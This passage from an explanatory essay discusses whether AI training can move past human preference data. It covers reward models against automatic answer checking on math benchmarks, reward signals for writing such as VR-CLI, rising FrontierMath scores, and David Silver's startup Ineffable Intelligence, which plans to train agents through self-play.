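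More surprisingly, a reward model trained on preferences improved MATH500 scores almost as much as checking the answers automatically did, even when all the training prompts were ordinary chat. On AIME, automatic checking raised the model's score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 11.7%. Relying on preferences therefore did little to limit this small model's improvement in mathematics, except perhaps on the hardest problems.

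However, almost any reasonable training might have helped a model that hadn't yet learned to answer questions properly. Yang and colleagues note that random rewards, or rewards for format alone, have sometimes raised scores too. A language model, rather than people, judged the chat answers, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The gap on Arena-Hard did remain after adjusting for length and formatting.

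Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites reports that training on mathematics and code improved general reasoning and performance on tasks involving tools, and that training on puzzles and games improved reasoning. The paper argues that the result depends on the reasoning strategy the model learns. Yang and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. They also cite work in which reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

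The difficulty is clearest in writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models optimised for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent text of low quality. A commentator who celebrated the Riemann proof wrote in the same newsletter that AIs "remain remarkably bad at" writing. This is only one person's opinion, but it fits expert readers' preference for human prose over AI passages written from instructions alone.

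Researchers are trying to find better signals for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* trains a reward model to recognise expert writing. This replaces the general public's taste with the experts' work, but if the reward model can no longer distinguish the policy's writing from an expert's, it has nothing more to teach. Another method, VR-CLI, asks a model to plan the next chapter of a story and rewards

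100 × (1 − perplexity of the real chapter with the plan / perplexity without it)

where perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a fixed language model. A plan that lowers it from 20 to 18 earns 10 points. No rater is involved, but the reward favours plans that lead to what the author actually wrote, and an equally good plot that went elsewhere might earn nothing.

The evidence is thinner for advice and research judgement. Chat tests can include requests for advice, but they don't record what happened to people who followed it. Proving a theorem is different from choosing which theorem is worth proving, and because Alpoge took part in the Riemann work, it's hard to credit Claude alone with that choice. A better test would have models choose among open research questions and have specialists judge those choices after the results were known.

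### What the rise in test scores can show

Scores on some checkable tasks have risen quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, so they aren't directly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the increase.

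The models clearly improved, but that doesn't show that ratings had been holding them back. Over the same period, developers may also have improved the original training data, used larger models, or let models reason for longer before answering. They don't publish how much each training signal contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each signal, as Yin and colleagues did on a much smaller scale.

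### Silver's bet on learning without human data

David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence on the view that human data is the limit. The company plans to train agents by trial and error in simulated worlds. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes its goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers knowledge for itself. In Yang and colleagues' terms, this approach points towards levels 3 and 4.

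Investors have put a lot of money into the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round. In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six senior people as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.

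Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company had no product at that point. Its funding and hires show confidence in Silver, but they are not evidence that the method works outside games. The best evidence for the method comes from his earlier work on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaStar is a less pure example because it began by imitating human players.

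AlphaZero could play millions of games under exact rules, each with a clear result. To train agents this way in medicine or teaching, Ineffable Intelligence would need simulated patients or students who respond as real ones do. Building those simulations without human data may be harder than training the agents that learn in them.
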